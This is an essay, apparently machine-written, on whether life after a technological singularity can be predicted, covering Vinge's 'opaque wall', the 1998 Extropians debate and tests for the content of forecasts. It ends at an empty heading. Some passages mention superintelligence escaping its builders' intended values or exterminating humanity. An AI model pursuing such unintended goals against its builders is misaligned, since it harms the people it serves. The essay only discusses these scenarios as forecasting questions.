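# Can anyone describe the world after a technological singularity?

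## The objection, and what a prediction must do to say something

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds more capable than human ones drive change. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term with a magazine piece in 1983 and an essay in 1993. Most accounts involve superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers disagree about whether such a mind would be a machine or an enhanced human, and about whether unpredictability is part of what "singularity" means. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter by an advocate, acknowledges that people use the phrase in many ways before giving its own definition.

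By 2026 several people who run AI companies were speaking of the singularity in the present tense. In July of that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now in the singularity". Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said instead that humanity was in its "foothills".

Critics have long complained that people who expect a singularity say nothing definite about it. This complaint takes at least three forms, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. Some critics find advocates vague about how anyone would get from present computers to a superhuman mind. Others find them vague about the world such minds would make. Still others object to dates and figures that look exact but that nobody could check.

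### The complaint in its critics' words

People inside the movement asked early on how the predicted results would be achieved. In 2001 a software engineer who signed as samantha wrote in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a mailing-list thread about how soon a singularity might arrive, that a project promising so large a result in seven years ought to be sharing working plans, and that none had appeared. "I look for the engineering when I hear projections like this," samantha added. In the same thread Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which meant to build such a machine, listed the steps ahead: tax-exempt status, a design concrete enough for engineers to start on, money, engineers, work. These steps are definite, but they leave out most of the engineering that samantha was asking about.

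Later critics made the same demand of other advocates. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) objected that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had declared AI socially dangerous "without any detailed diagnosis of the methods, goals and successes of AI". *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that the institute's arguments were "too vague" for anyone to build a tight case against them. This second complaint is more about reasoning than engineering, but in both cases an opponent cannot find the step to attack.

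One objection to predictions about life after a singularity is that they don't specify what will happen. The bluntest version is a parody by Yudkowsky (2007). Among the meanings of "singularity" that annoyed him, he included apocalyptism, the belief that "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen". He was mocking newspaper readers who had missed the arguments, not making the objection himself. Advocates have in fact written descriptions, whether or not they are any good. *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, an early web page, offers "educated guesses about the nature of life after Vernor Vinge's Singularity", based on a long design document for one particular self-improving machine.

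Critics who object to figures nobody could check usually target the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of him, quotes his forecast that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), thought most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that "they border on the unfalsifiable". Futurismic's *shonky futurism debunking kurzweil* (2010) summarized Rennie's article as a recipe for wording a prediction loosely and arguing afterwards that it came true.

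Better-stated predictions would presumably satisfy all these critics, but not Horner. In *Googling the Future*, he holds that profound scepticism is the only rational response to futurism, because the trouble with forecasting goes beyond poor technique and thin evidence. If he is right, a singularity forecast precise enough to satisfy the other critics would deserve no more belief than a sloppy one. This is an objection to trusting forecasts, but it gives no reason to think they lack content.

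### A quarrel about detail

In August 2009 a software designer who had been writing sceptically about the singularity announced on his blog, Weird Things (2009), that Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute, had offered to send him replies. Before the replies arrived, the blogger wrote that Vassar dealt with theory while he himself put things into practice.

They first argued about money. Vassar, on Weird Things, supposed that half the world's research spending over the next 36 years would go to relevant fields, and a tenth of that half to relevant work within them, which came to nearly a trillion dollars. (The sum implies world spending of about $550 billion a year.) The blogger did not dispute the arithmetic, but he denied that the money would achieve anything, since laboratories with other priorities do not converge by accident on the very specific task of turning people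 into immortal machines. He had the better argument on this point, because Vassar had shown that a well-funded programme was affordable, but not that one existed or would succeed.

In the third round, Vassar disputed the blogger's repeated claim that Kurzweil "doesn't bother with the details". He wrote on Weird Things that this was a poor description of a man who had written a copiously referenced book of six or seven hundred pages. Vassar granted that Kurzweil had not spelled out each of the hundreds of thousands of patentable ideas his vision would need, but said, "If he could do that we would already be there." The blogger replied that the book's length did not make it detailed. He said Kurzweil's books explained current research exhaustively and extrapolated it, but left the functional requirements "rather vague and fuzzy". He allowed that this was fine in popular science, but said it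 was useless to anyone who had to write a specification.

Both men had a point. As Vassar's remark about patents implies, a critic cannot reasonably ask a forecaster for an invention's blueprint, because anyone who has the blueprint has more or less made the invention. But a forecaster can offer something between a blueprint and an extrapolated curve, such as a list of the problems in the way and a sign that would show outsiders when one had been solved. The blogger was asking for something of this kind, which a page count does not provide.

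The whole argument was about means. The two came closest to discussing the aftermath in the second round, on Weird Things, which dealt with mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. In that round the sceptic, not Vassar, made the definite claim that if a simulated brain were conscious, an experimenter whose test crashed it would have committed homicide. Vassar thought that whether simulated people were conscious had no bearing on their practical effects.

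A year later the blogger's complaint had changed. In Weird Things' *the tech prophet's visions get graded by ieee* (2010), he wrote that Kurzweil had a good feel for where technology was going but went "off the rails" when he tried to fill in the details, which tended to belong ten to thirty years later than the dates he gave. This criticism is much more damaging to a forecaster, and it is incompatible with calling the same predictions empty, because a prediction can be wrong only if it makes a claim.

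Two advocates of the time compiled objections with replies, but neither included the charge of vagueness, that advocates fail to describe the singularity or its aftermath. The closest of the fourteen objections in Sotala's *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* is the eleventh, that "Friendliness", the property of a machine that keeps it benevolent towards people, is too vaguely defined. Sotala conceded that researchers did not yet know what they should be building, let alone how, and he took this as a reason to spend more on the problem. McCabe's *Singularity Objections* (2008), a mailing-list post of replies on exponential growth, answered the claims that Moore's law was slowing, that the singularity was the Rapture in secular dress, and that forecasters always place big changes within their own lifetimes. McCabe's omission means little, since his post covers one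 topic and repeats some of Sotala's answers almost word for word.

The objections that do appear include "There are limits to everything", "Machines will never be placed in positions of power" and "Development towards AI will be gradual". Each contradicts a claim, so the people who raised them understood advocates to be making claims that could be contradicted.

### What advocates assert

The oldest of these assertions is the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a passage quoted on the website organism.earth, Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.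 Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design one better than itself, and each successor could do the same, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument's weakness is that a better designer may still face a harder design problem, and the gains could shrink from one generation to the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) focuses on this weakness and does not call the hypothesis vague. He argues that the hypothesis that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

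Good was only one source of the idea. In 2007, Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He treated each as a school with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, whose core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version adds that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

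Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future "weirder by far than most science fiction". The strong version is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable. Reason magazine (2007) traced this to Vinge's trouble writing fiction about such a future, in which people would be to the new intelligence as ants are to us.

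The third school is the intelligence explosion, in which Yudkowsky included both himself and Good. Its core claim is that improvements in intelligence feed back into further improvements. The strong version is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

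The three schools disagree sharply about what can be predicted. The accelerating change school holds that we can forecast when changes will come, while the event horizon school holds that no one can. The intelligence explosion school makes claims about how fast the process would run and roughly where it would end, but not about what the resulting minds would want or do. Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, suppose someone describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This contradicts the event horizon school, which allows no such forecast, and also the intelligence explosion school, which holds that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

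Singularity advocates' reputation for vagueness probably comes partly from their disagreements. A reader who hears one advocate say that the date is 2045, and another say that nothing can be known, may conclude that advocates as a group have no definite view, when the two hold definite but incompatible views.

### Two tests

When critics of the singularity call a claim vague, they mean that nobody can tell which outcomes would make it false. This has little to do with the technical sense in philosophy, where a word is vague if it has borderline cases. Removing grains one at a time from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, but no particular grain makes the difference. Nearly every useful word has borderline cases like this, including "superintelligence". Wilks notes that Bostrom himself concedes that his preliminary definition, on which a superintelligence would "greatly outperform" the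 best human minds, is vague. The concession does little to weaken the definition, because plenty of imaginable machines would clearly meet it or clearly fail it, even though no sharp line separates outperforming from greatly outperforming.

A claim's content is what it rules out or makes less likely. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has more content the more it forbids, and the idea extends to probabilities. For each possible outcome *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that someone gives it before accepting the claim, and *p*(*x*) the probability afterwards. If *p*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every *x*, the claim has no content for that person. If *p*(*x*) falls to zero for some *x*, the claim has ruled that outcome out.

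In a 1959 passage that Stafforini quotes in a collection on the subject, Good wrote that once a machine can design a better one, an "explosion" will clearly occur, people will no longer need to work, and the result will be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. To use invented numbers, a reader who imagines such a machine might put 80% on people still having to work for a living, 10% on Utopia and 10% on extermination. If she believes Good, the 80% falls to zero and the other two rise to 50% each. She had given those two outcomes a combined probability of only 20%, so she has learned a good deal, log₂ 5 or about 2.3 bits. But she still considers Utopia and extermination equally likely, and on the question of which will happen, which most people would care about most, she has learned only what the answer depends on.

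The clairvoyance test, which decision analysts often credit to Ronald Howard of Stanford, checks whether a claim is worded precisely enough to be judged. Analysts imagine a clairvoyant who sees every physical detail of the future but has no gift for interpretation. The claim fails if she would have to make a judgement call or ask what the speaker meant before she could say whether it came true.

The prediction "life will be transformed beyond recognition" has a little content, since it would count against it if life in 2100 were like today's but with better telephones. But it fits paradise, extinction, and an otherwise ordinary world in which everyone lives underwater. The clairvoyant also couldn't judge it without knowing whose life is meant and who must fail to recognise it. A farmer from 1800 might find today's cities unrecognisable, or might easily pick out the markets, weddings and lawsuits.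 A speaker who wants to have been right can therefore choose whichever reading fits what happened.

The prediction "before the end of 2045, world economic output, as the World Bank reports it, will at least double within twelve months" excludes nearly everything an ordinary forecaster expects, because world output has lately grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than two decades. The clairvoyant needs only to look up the figures. But a singularity might do away with the World Bank, or with money, a problem that anyone writing about this subject faces. The prediction therefore needs a rule for that case, for instance that it counts as false if the figures stop.

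A prediction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. "In 2100 there will either be human beings or not" passes the clairvoyance test but has no content, because it is true whatever happens. Kurzweil's prediction of a billionfold increase in "effective intelligence" has content, because it would be false if nobody were any cleverer in 2045. But it fails the clairvoyance test. Effective intelligence has no agreed unit, so the clairvoyant could not tell a billionfold gain from a millionfold one, and the figure only makes the prediction sound precise. The announcements of 2026 fail in the same way. Altman puts humanity inside the singularity and Hassabis puts it in the foothills, and a complete record of the year's events would not settle which of them is right, because it would not include a definition of the singularity.

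### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition is met. For example, "If it rains on Saturday, fewer than a hundred people will come" puts a probability on the attendance given rain, but not on rain itself. If Saturday is dry, the forecast lapses, like a bet on a cancelled race, and is neither right nor wrong.

Nearly every claim about life after a singularity has this conditional form, even when its author omits the "if", because it presupposes that a singularity happens. Good's passage of 1959 begins with "once a machine is designed that is good enough". *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"* summarises the philosopher's reconstruction of Good's argument, which makes the structure explicit. It argues that there will be human-level AI; that if there is, AI above human level will follow soon after; that if that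 happens, AI far above human level will follow soon after; and that there will therefore be AI far above human level. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters". A reader can estimate the probability of each premise, given the earlier ones, and multiply. Someone who is fairly confident of each premise, giving 70% to the first and 70% to each "if" given what precedes it, should give the whole chain about 34%.

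Because these predictions are conditional, a person who doubts that a singularity will ever happen can still ask whether an account of its aftermath is sensible, just as one can judge an evacuation plan without expecting a flood. But nobody can check the account against events until a singularity happens, and a forecaster whose predicted world fails to appear can always say that the singularity has not happened yet.

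Both the "if" and the "then" of a prediction must therefore pass the clairvoyance test. Chalmers's defeaters are global catastrophes such as nuclear war or a major asteroid strike, which a clairvoyant could easily identify. If he had counted any disappointing slowdown as a defeater, nothing that happened could have proved him wrong. He would need to replace "soon after" with a number of years before she could judge it. The condition in *rebooting the singularity*, a recent defence, needs more work. It posits rapid technological progress after AI systems "become able to contribute to AI research". Engineers have used software to design better computers for decades, so on a generous reading of "AI" and "contribute" this condition was met long ago. If the systems must do the research without people, it may not have been met yet.

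Vinge's claim is also conditional, but its second half is peculiar. If minds greater than ours arrive, he wrote in 1993, "our old models must be discarded", and what comes after is behind an "opaque wall".

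## Vinge's "opaque wall" and the dispute of 1998

In March 1993 Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract of the symposium version, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

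### The argument of 1993

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in its version for magazine readers, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, the link between a person and a machine might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human mind. The first three depended on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

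He then argued that progress would speed up. Natural selection tests a design by whether the animals that have it survive. People can simulate the result in their heads instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would take us into a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He also expected Good's intelligence explosion, with each round of improvement shorter than the last.

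Vinge concluded from this that the old models would fail and "a new reality" would rule. He gave little argument for this step, although most of the later dispute was about it. Presumably he meant that people's models of economies, wars and elections assume that human minds make the decisions, at human speed. If that assumption became false, the models might well give wrong answers, but it doesn't follow that nobody could build better ones.

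Vinge drew his evidence from his fellow novelists. "Hard" science-fiction writers, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, had once been able to place posthuman beings (successors of humanity with far greater abilities) millions of years away. Now, he wrote, their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even a story about an empire of a few planets now seemed to need characters cleverer than its author.

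Vinge's "opaque wall" began as a description of some writers' experience of trying to imagine the future. That experience is evidence that few people had a good picture of the world after superhuman minds appear, but only weak evidence that nobody could have one. Novelists also need a fuller picture than forecasters do. A demographer may be able to estimate the population of Lagos in 2080 without being able to write a convincing story set there.

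The Long Now Foundation traces the singularity metaphor to black holes, quoting Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity inside one, the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down. In 1998 Vinge explained that he had in mind a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary, and that he did not mean anything becomes infinite. In Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two point masses is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², which grows without limit as the distance *r* shrinks to zero. When two real planets collide, the force stays finite because planets are not points, so a physicist who wants to know what happens switches to a model in which they have size. On this reading, forecasters who reach a singularity should look for a better model rather than give up.

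Vinge's essay also describes what might be beyond the wall. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog would add up to any human insight. He wrote that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allow. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Some minds of roughly human ability might survive only as components, so single-minded that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today. He also thought that a mind that never grew could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop.

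These descriptions could turn out to be false. If the minds that ran the world in some later century were as separate and unchangeable as human ones, Vinge would have been wrong about what he called essential features of the singularity. He also predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of more complex machines. Clock speeds did stall around the middle of that decade, but mainly because chips were overheating, and engineers kept improving processors in other ways.

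### The story Campbell refused

Vinge had met the difficulty he ascribed to novelists at the start of his own career. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he had planned a story about a device that amplified intelligence, which would be tried on a chimpanzee before the human hero. His younger sister, a tenth-grader, told him that apart from the chimpanzee it sounded pretty dull. So he wrote the chimpanzee story first and saved the "important" one for later. The chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in 1966 in Analog, which John W. Campbell edited.

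Campbell turned down the sequel. According to *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a web page about the episode, he told Vinge that nobody, including the two of them, could write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Classics of Science Fiction's *if we cant imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) repeats the anecdote from the writer Ted Chiang and calls the reasoning silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945.

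The comparison is a little unfair to Campbell. A writer can describe a rocket by what it does, but Campbell was refusing a story with a superhuman character, and readers expect to follow a character's thoughts. His refusal therefore doesn't show that a superhuman's behavior would be unpredictable. Dog owners can predict how their dog will react to the doorbell without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

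More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints a passage in which Vinge imagined bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997 in a time machine. Vinge thought someone could explain to Twain in a day or two how the modern world works, and that Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same tour would remain "permanently clueless". In Vinge's view, people could come to understand earlier technical change as Twain would, but change after the singularity would leave them in the position of the goldfish.

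This comparison supports a different claim from the one about the wall. The wall is about predicting the new world beforehand, whereas Vinge's comparison implies that people would not understand it even afterwards, with a patient guide. Twain could not have foreseen 1997, but he could have understood it once he saw it. If failing to foresee the future were enough for a singularity, there would have been one between Twain's day and ours. Either claim could be true without the other. Weather forecasters cannot predict the weather three weeks ahead, but they understand why they can't. A goldfish can learn that a hand above the tank means food without understanding why.

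Vinge often conflated the two, most boldly in Wired's *Singular Visionary*, where he said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Asked in the same interview how far he would travel through time with a round-trip ticket, he chose fifty years into the future. He said that if he was right about the singularity, it would have happened by then, and if he was wrong, fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it could not. He expected to bring back information that might be profitable, which suggests he thought a visitor could learn something.

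### Thirty-four invitations

By 1998 "completely unknowable" had become a popular phrase among people who discussed the future online. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that these conversations wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians mailing list, where people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology exchanged ideas. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Good were invited but did not comment. Most of the thirteen who did were already part of the Extropian circle.

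Even so, they criticized Vinge, most often for claiming that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge noted this with interest. In his experience, people had usually doubted that anyone could make a machine as intelligent as a human, but this group mostly accepted that it was possible.

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, began by distinguishing three claims in the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become so fast that a graph of it looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond ours will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that people before the singularity cannot know what the world after it will be like. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If progress exploded and superhuman machines appeared, but somebody had correctly predicted the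 result, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge was wrong about. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

A year earlier, Bostrom had given a reason for leaving Unpredictability out. In a September 1997 mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, he replied to Dan Clemmensen, who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom wrote that this definition would make the singularity "observer-moment relative". If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded all around him. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion itself.

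This is a good objection. Whether an event such as an eclipse happens doesn't depend on what anyone knew beforehand. But if a singularity is defined by unpredictability, it depends on the observer, as a horizon does. A singularity in 2040 might be real for a newspaper reader and not for a well-informed engineer, and it could stop being real for the reader if he learned enough to predict what followed.

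Vinge discussed the alternative name, "horizon", in a message to the list on 19 September 1998. He agreed that it would be the more proper term for someone who became superhuman, but he kept the term "singularity". To him, "horizon" suggested a person who walks on and remains the same person, and he doubted that this would happen. He wrote that a child contains everything that was in the embryo, but the change is too great to describe as an embryo going further along a road. This is a fair point about personal identity, but it does not answer Bostrom's objection, which concerned the definition rather than the size of the change.

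### A reason to steer

In his comment, Bostrom also argued against total unpredictability. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, he wrote, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how any present action would affect the result.

Suppose a government can choose between programme A and programme B for building a superhuman machine. Let *v*(*x*) be how good a possible later world *x* would be. The government should compare the sum of *p*(*x* | A)*v*(*x*) over all *x* with the sum of *p*(*x* | B)*v*(*x*). If nobody can know anything about how the choice of programme affects the later world, then *p*(*x* | A) = *p*(*x* | B) for every *x*, and the two sums are equal whatever the government values. It might as well pick the cheaper programme. It could still have a reason to delay, since its citizens might enjoy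 the years before the singularity, but it would have no reason to prefer one kind of singularity to another.

Vinge could hardly accept this conclusion. In 1993 he had compared the singularity to an avalanche that people cannot stop but might set off in a better or worse way, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Anyone who looks for the right nudge assumes that its effects are at least partly foreseeable. Transpolitica still includes inherent unpredictability in its definition but argues that action is urgent, because people can expect the changes to be profound without knowing what they will be. But people who expect only that the changes will be profound know just that a great deal is at stake. To choose between A and B, they also need some idea of whether each would make the outcome better or worse.

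Bostrom thought that people could know quite a lot about the world after a singularity. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This contradicted Vinge's suggestion that we hear nothing from alien civilizations because they have become too weird for contact. Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents were competing, people should be able to use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

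He also proposed the "track hypothesis". People will create the superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values. Each set of values therefore defines an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the values favour. Once history is on the track to one attractor, it will end there. A forecaster can therefore make a short list of possible futures just by asking what the most influential people are likely to value around the time somebody builds the first superintelligence.

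This rules out a permanent stalemate between regions governed by different values, and a superintelligence that drifts from one purpose to another. But it holds only if the builders get the values they intended. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could produce something else, but treated this as the exception. His example was a machine whose only goal is to turn the universe into park benches, and he remarked that it was hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. That is reassuring only if builders get the machine they choose. If they often don't, the list of tracks may be very long, and it won't match what influential people want.

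Bostrom also saw limits to the hypothesis even where it held. A forecaster might know that the universe will contain as much pleasure as possible, but be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve this or what the pleasure would feel like. In that sense, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still predict many aspects of their behaviour. On 19 September 1998, near the end of the debate, he revised *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), a paper in which he proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction.

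### Goldfish, insects and computers

Hanson rejected Vinge's goldfish comparison. It assumes that creatures can be ranked by intelligence and that none can understand another ranked much higher. Hanson thought that this ignored what scientists had learned about minds. In theories of language, logic and computation, there is a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and systems with a few narrow abilities. Goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding at all. Humans are already general systems, so we should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, though somebody might have to explain new concepts to us. Groups can also handle complexity that one person cannot, as they already do with systems that no single member understands.

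He agreed that a greater variety of minds would make the future harder to see, but he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". If uncertainty grows with distance, as in fog, forecasters should widen their estimates gradually the further ahead they look, whereas a wall would mean trusting their estimates up to some date and discarding them afterwards.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, extended the argument from computation. He wrote that many people seem able to act as universal Turing machines, which means that with enough time and paper they could carry out any computation that a computer can. On this view, a superhuman mind would differ from ours only as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. He saw no evidence for a mind so far above ours that we would be like wristwatches beside a computer.

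Computers are universal only if they have unlimited time and storage. A machine with 4 kilobytes of memory and enough disks could in principle run any modern program, but it might take longer than its owner's lifetime to display the first screen. If a superhuman mind could explain a decision only in a proof that took a human ten thousand years to read, the decision would be comprehensible by Sullivan's definition but useless to anyone who had to act on it. Hanson's point about groups helps somewhat, since a thousand readers could share the work, but not if each page depended on the one before. Hanson and Sullivan gave good reasons to think that people would not be like goldfish beside a superhuman mind, but they did not show that people would keep up with one.

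Hal Finney (1998) argued that we might predict some posthuman behaviour even if a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect. People usually conclude from this comparison that we can understand nothing about posthumans, because insects understand nothing about us. Finney replied that insects probably understand nothing about anything, yet a butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. In effect, it carries a model of the world that includes people. It treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which serves it well because some people who approach butterflies want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do better still, living among people whose thoughts are entirely beyond them. We might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that matter to us and that we can describe in our own terms, without understanding posthuman thought.

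This undermines the step from "we can't understand them" to "we can't predict anything about them", but it gives us much less reason to expect that we could predict posthumans. Insects' models evolved over an enormous number of generations as those with worse models died, whereas we have never dealt with posthumans. Insects also fail to predict some of the human actions that affect them most, such as building a car park over an ant colony. They are best at predicting how individual people behave at close range, but the most likely danger from far more capable beings may be a project that has nothing to do with us.

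The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen read "unknowable" as "unpredictable" and argued that to predict is only to give some futures higher probabilities than others. Before the American election of 1996, for example, people considered Clinton a strong favourite but not a certain winner. Forecasters could at least exclude futures that break physical laws, and physicists were still finding new limits in old theories. In 1982, two groups used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists had also shown that one problem, Succinct Circuit Value, has no efficient solution even on a quantum computer. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was not sure that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would evolve, though these are what most people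 have in mind when they ask what the world will be like.

Several contributors worried more about how people used the claim than about whether it was true. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick quoted a complaint by Anders Sandberg, a fellow contributor, that many discussions end with someone announcing that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. Sandberg compared this to the way believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He was criticising one conception of the singularity in particular, in which people become something wholly different and unknowable, and had listed the more modest idea of a prediction horizon separately. Hanson applied the complaint to Vinge's word "unknowable", which he said had become a mental block. He said some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying to analyse what came next, and begged Vinge to rebuke those fans.

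### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge replied to all thirteen and restated his position. He said that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that, if it existed, it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and thought it was still very credible.

Vinge did not abandon the strong form. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but that his intuition still favoured unknowability. He admitted, though, that over the previous five or ten years he had also come to find a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no bigger than a human mind. People are aware of only a small part of what goes on in their own heads, and depend on the rest for many things, including creativity.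 A superhuman might be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose decisions rest on a vast amount of unconscious work. Vinge called this situation "fairly imaginable", which conflicts with the idea of an opaque wall.

Vinge gave Hanson only part of the rebuke Hanson had asked for. He said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation was "a matter of life and death". Vinge in effect conceded Bostrom's argument about steering, at least for a slow transition, because speculation could save lives only if some of it was right.

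Vinge gave up one claim about the world after the singularity that was precise enough for Nielsen, a physicist, to refute in 1998. Vinge recalled having said, either himself or through a character, that after the singularity people could attain any goal that a human being can state and whose success can be objectively measured. Nielsen's limits contradict this. Sending a message faster than light is a goal that is easy to state and whose success is easy to measure, but if the physics is right, no intelligence can do it. Vinge agreed that some clear goals were beyond anyone's reach.

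He also listed signs that a singularity was or was not coming. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had never come by citing a half-joking law, which Vinge called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. It holds that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of that power would add the same fixed amount. Vinge admitted that he had given no quantitative meaning to "effectiveness". The signs of a future without a singularity would be continuing disasters with large computer systems, and programmers who still specified exactly what their programs should do. Signs of a singularity would be a turn to non-deterministic, biological methods for the largest systems, research groups that no longer lacked skilled people, and lasting technological unemployment. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best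 describe the most powerful systems.

Vinge deserves some credit for predicting the shift to less deterministic methods, which has happened, though somewhat late. Engineers now train the largest AI systems on data instead of writing out their rules, and often cannot say in advance how a system will behave. But all his symptoms could only help an observer judge whether a singularity is coming, not what the world will be like afterwards or whether people will understand it.

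The same is true of the ranking that he sent to the list in a message of 16 September. He called it foolish to bet, but put first a very sudden takeoff in a system whose intelligence was spread over many small parts. Second was no singularity at all, because programmers never learned to manage complexity. Tied for third were two gentler routes, the amplification of human intelligence by machines and "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology gradually become something like a single organism. He gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how much likelier he thought the sudden takeoff was than no singularity, and it's hard to say what would count against him.

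To describe the aftermath, Vinge attached a short essay he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. He introduced it as one "possible flavor of unknowability", and added a "[sic]" and a smiling face. He argued that people fear the posthuman era because they think of how humans treat animals. He preferred to think of bacteria, which exchange genes across what would otherwise be species boundaries, so that the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. Corporations compete in a similar way, since a failed firm's knowledge can survive it. Vinge imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which competition would be more like sharing than a fight to the death. The boundaries of the nodes would shift constantly. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human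 size, for other jobs.

The essay presents a scenario, a connected story of one possible future, which Vinge did not claim was the most likely. The scenario is specific enough to exclude a world of permanently and jealously separate machine minds. Vinge gave little support for it. He showed that competition can preserve what the losers know, but not that superhuman minds would compete in this way rather than as wolves or empires do. He also said almost nothing about people who had not joined the system, beyond hoping that their world need not be cruel.

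### "O.K. Uncle"

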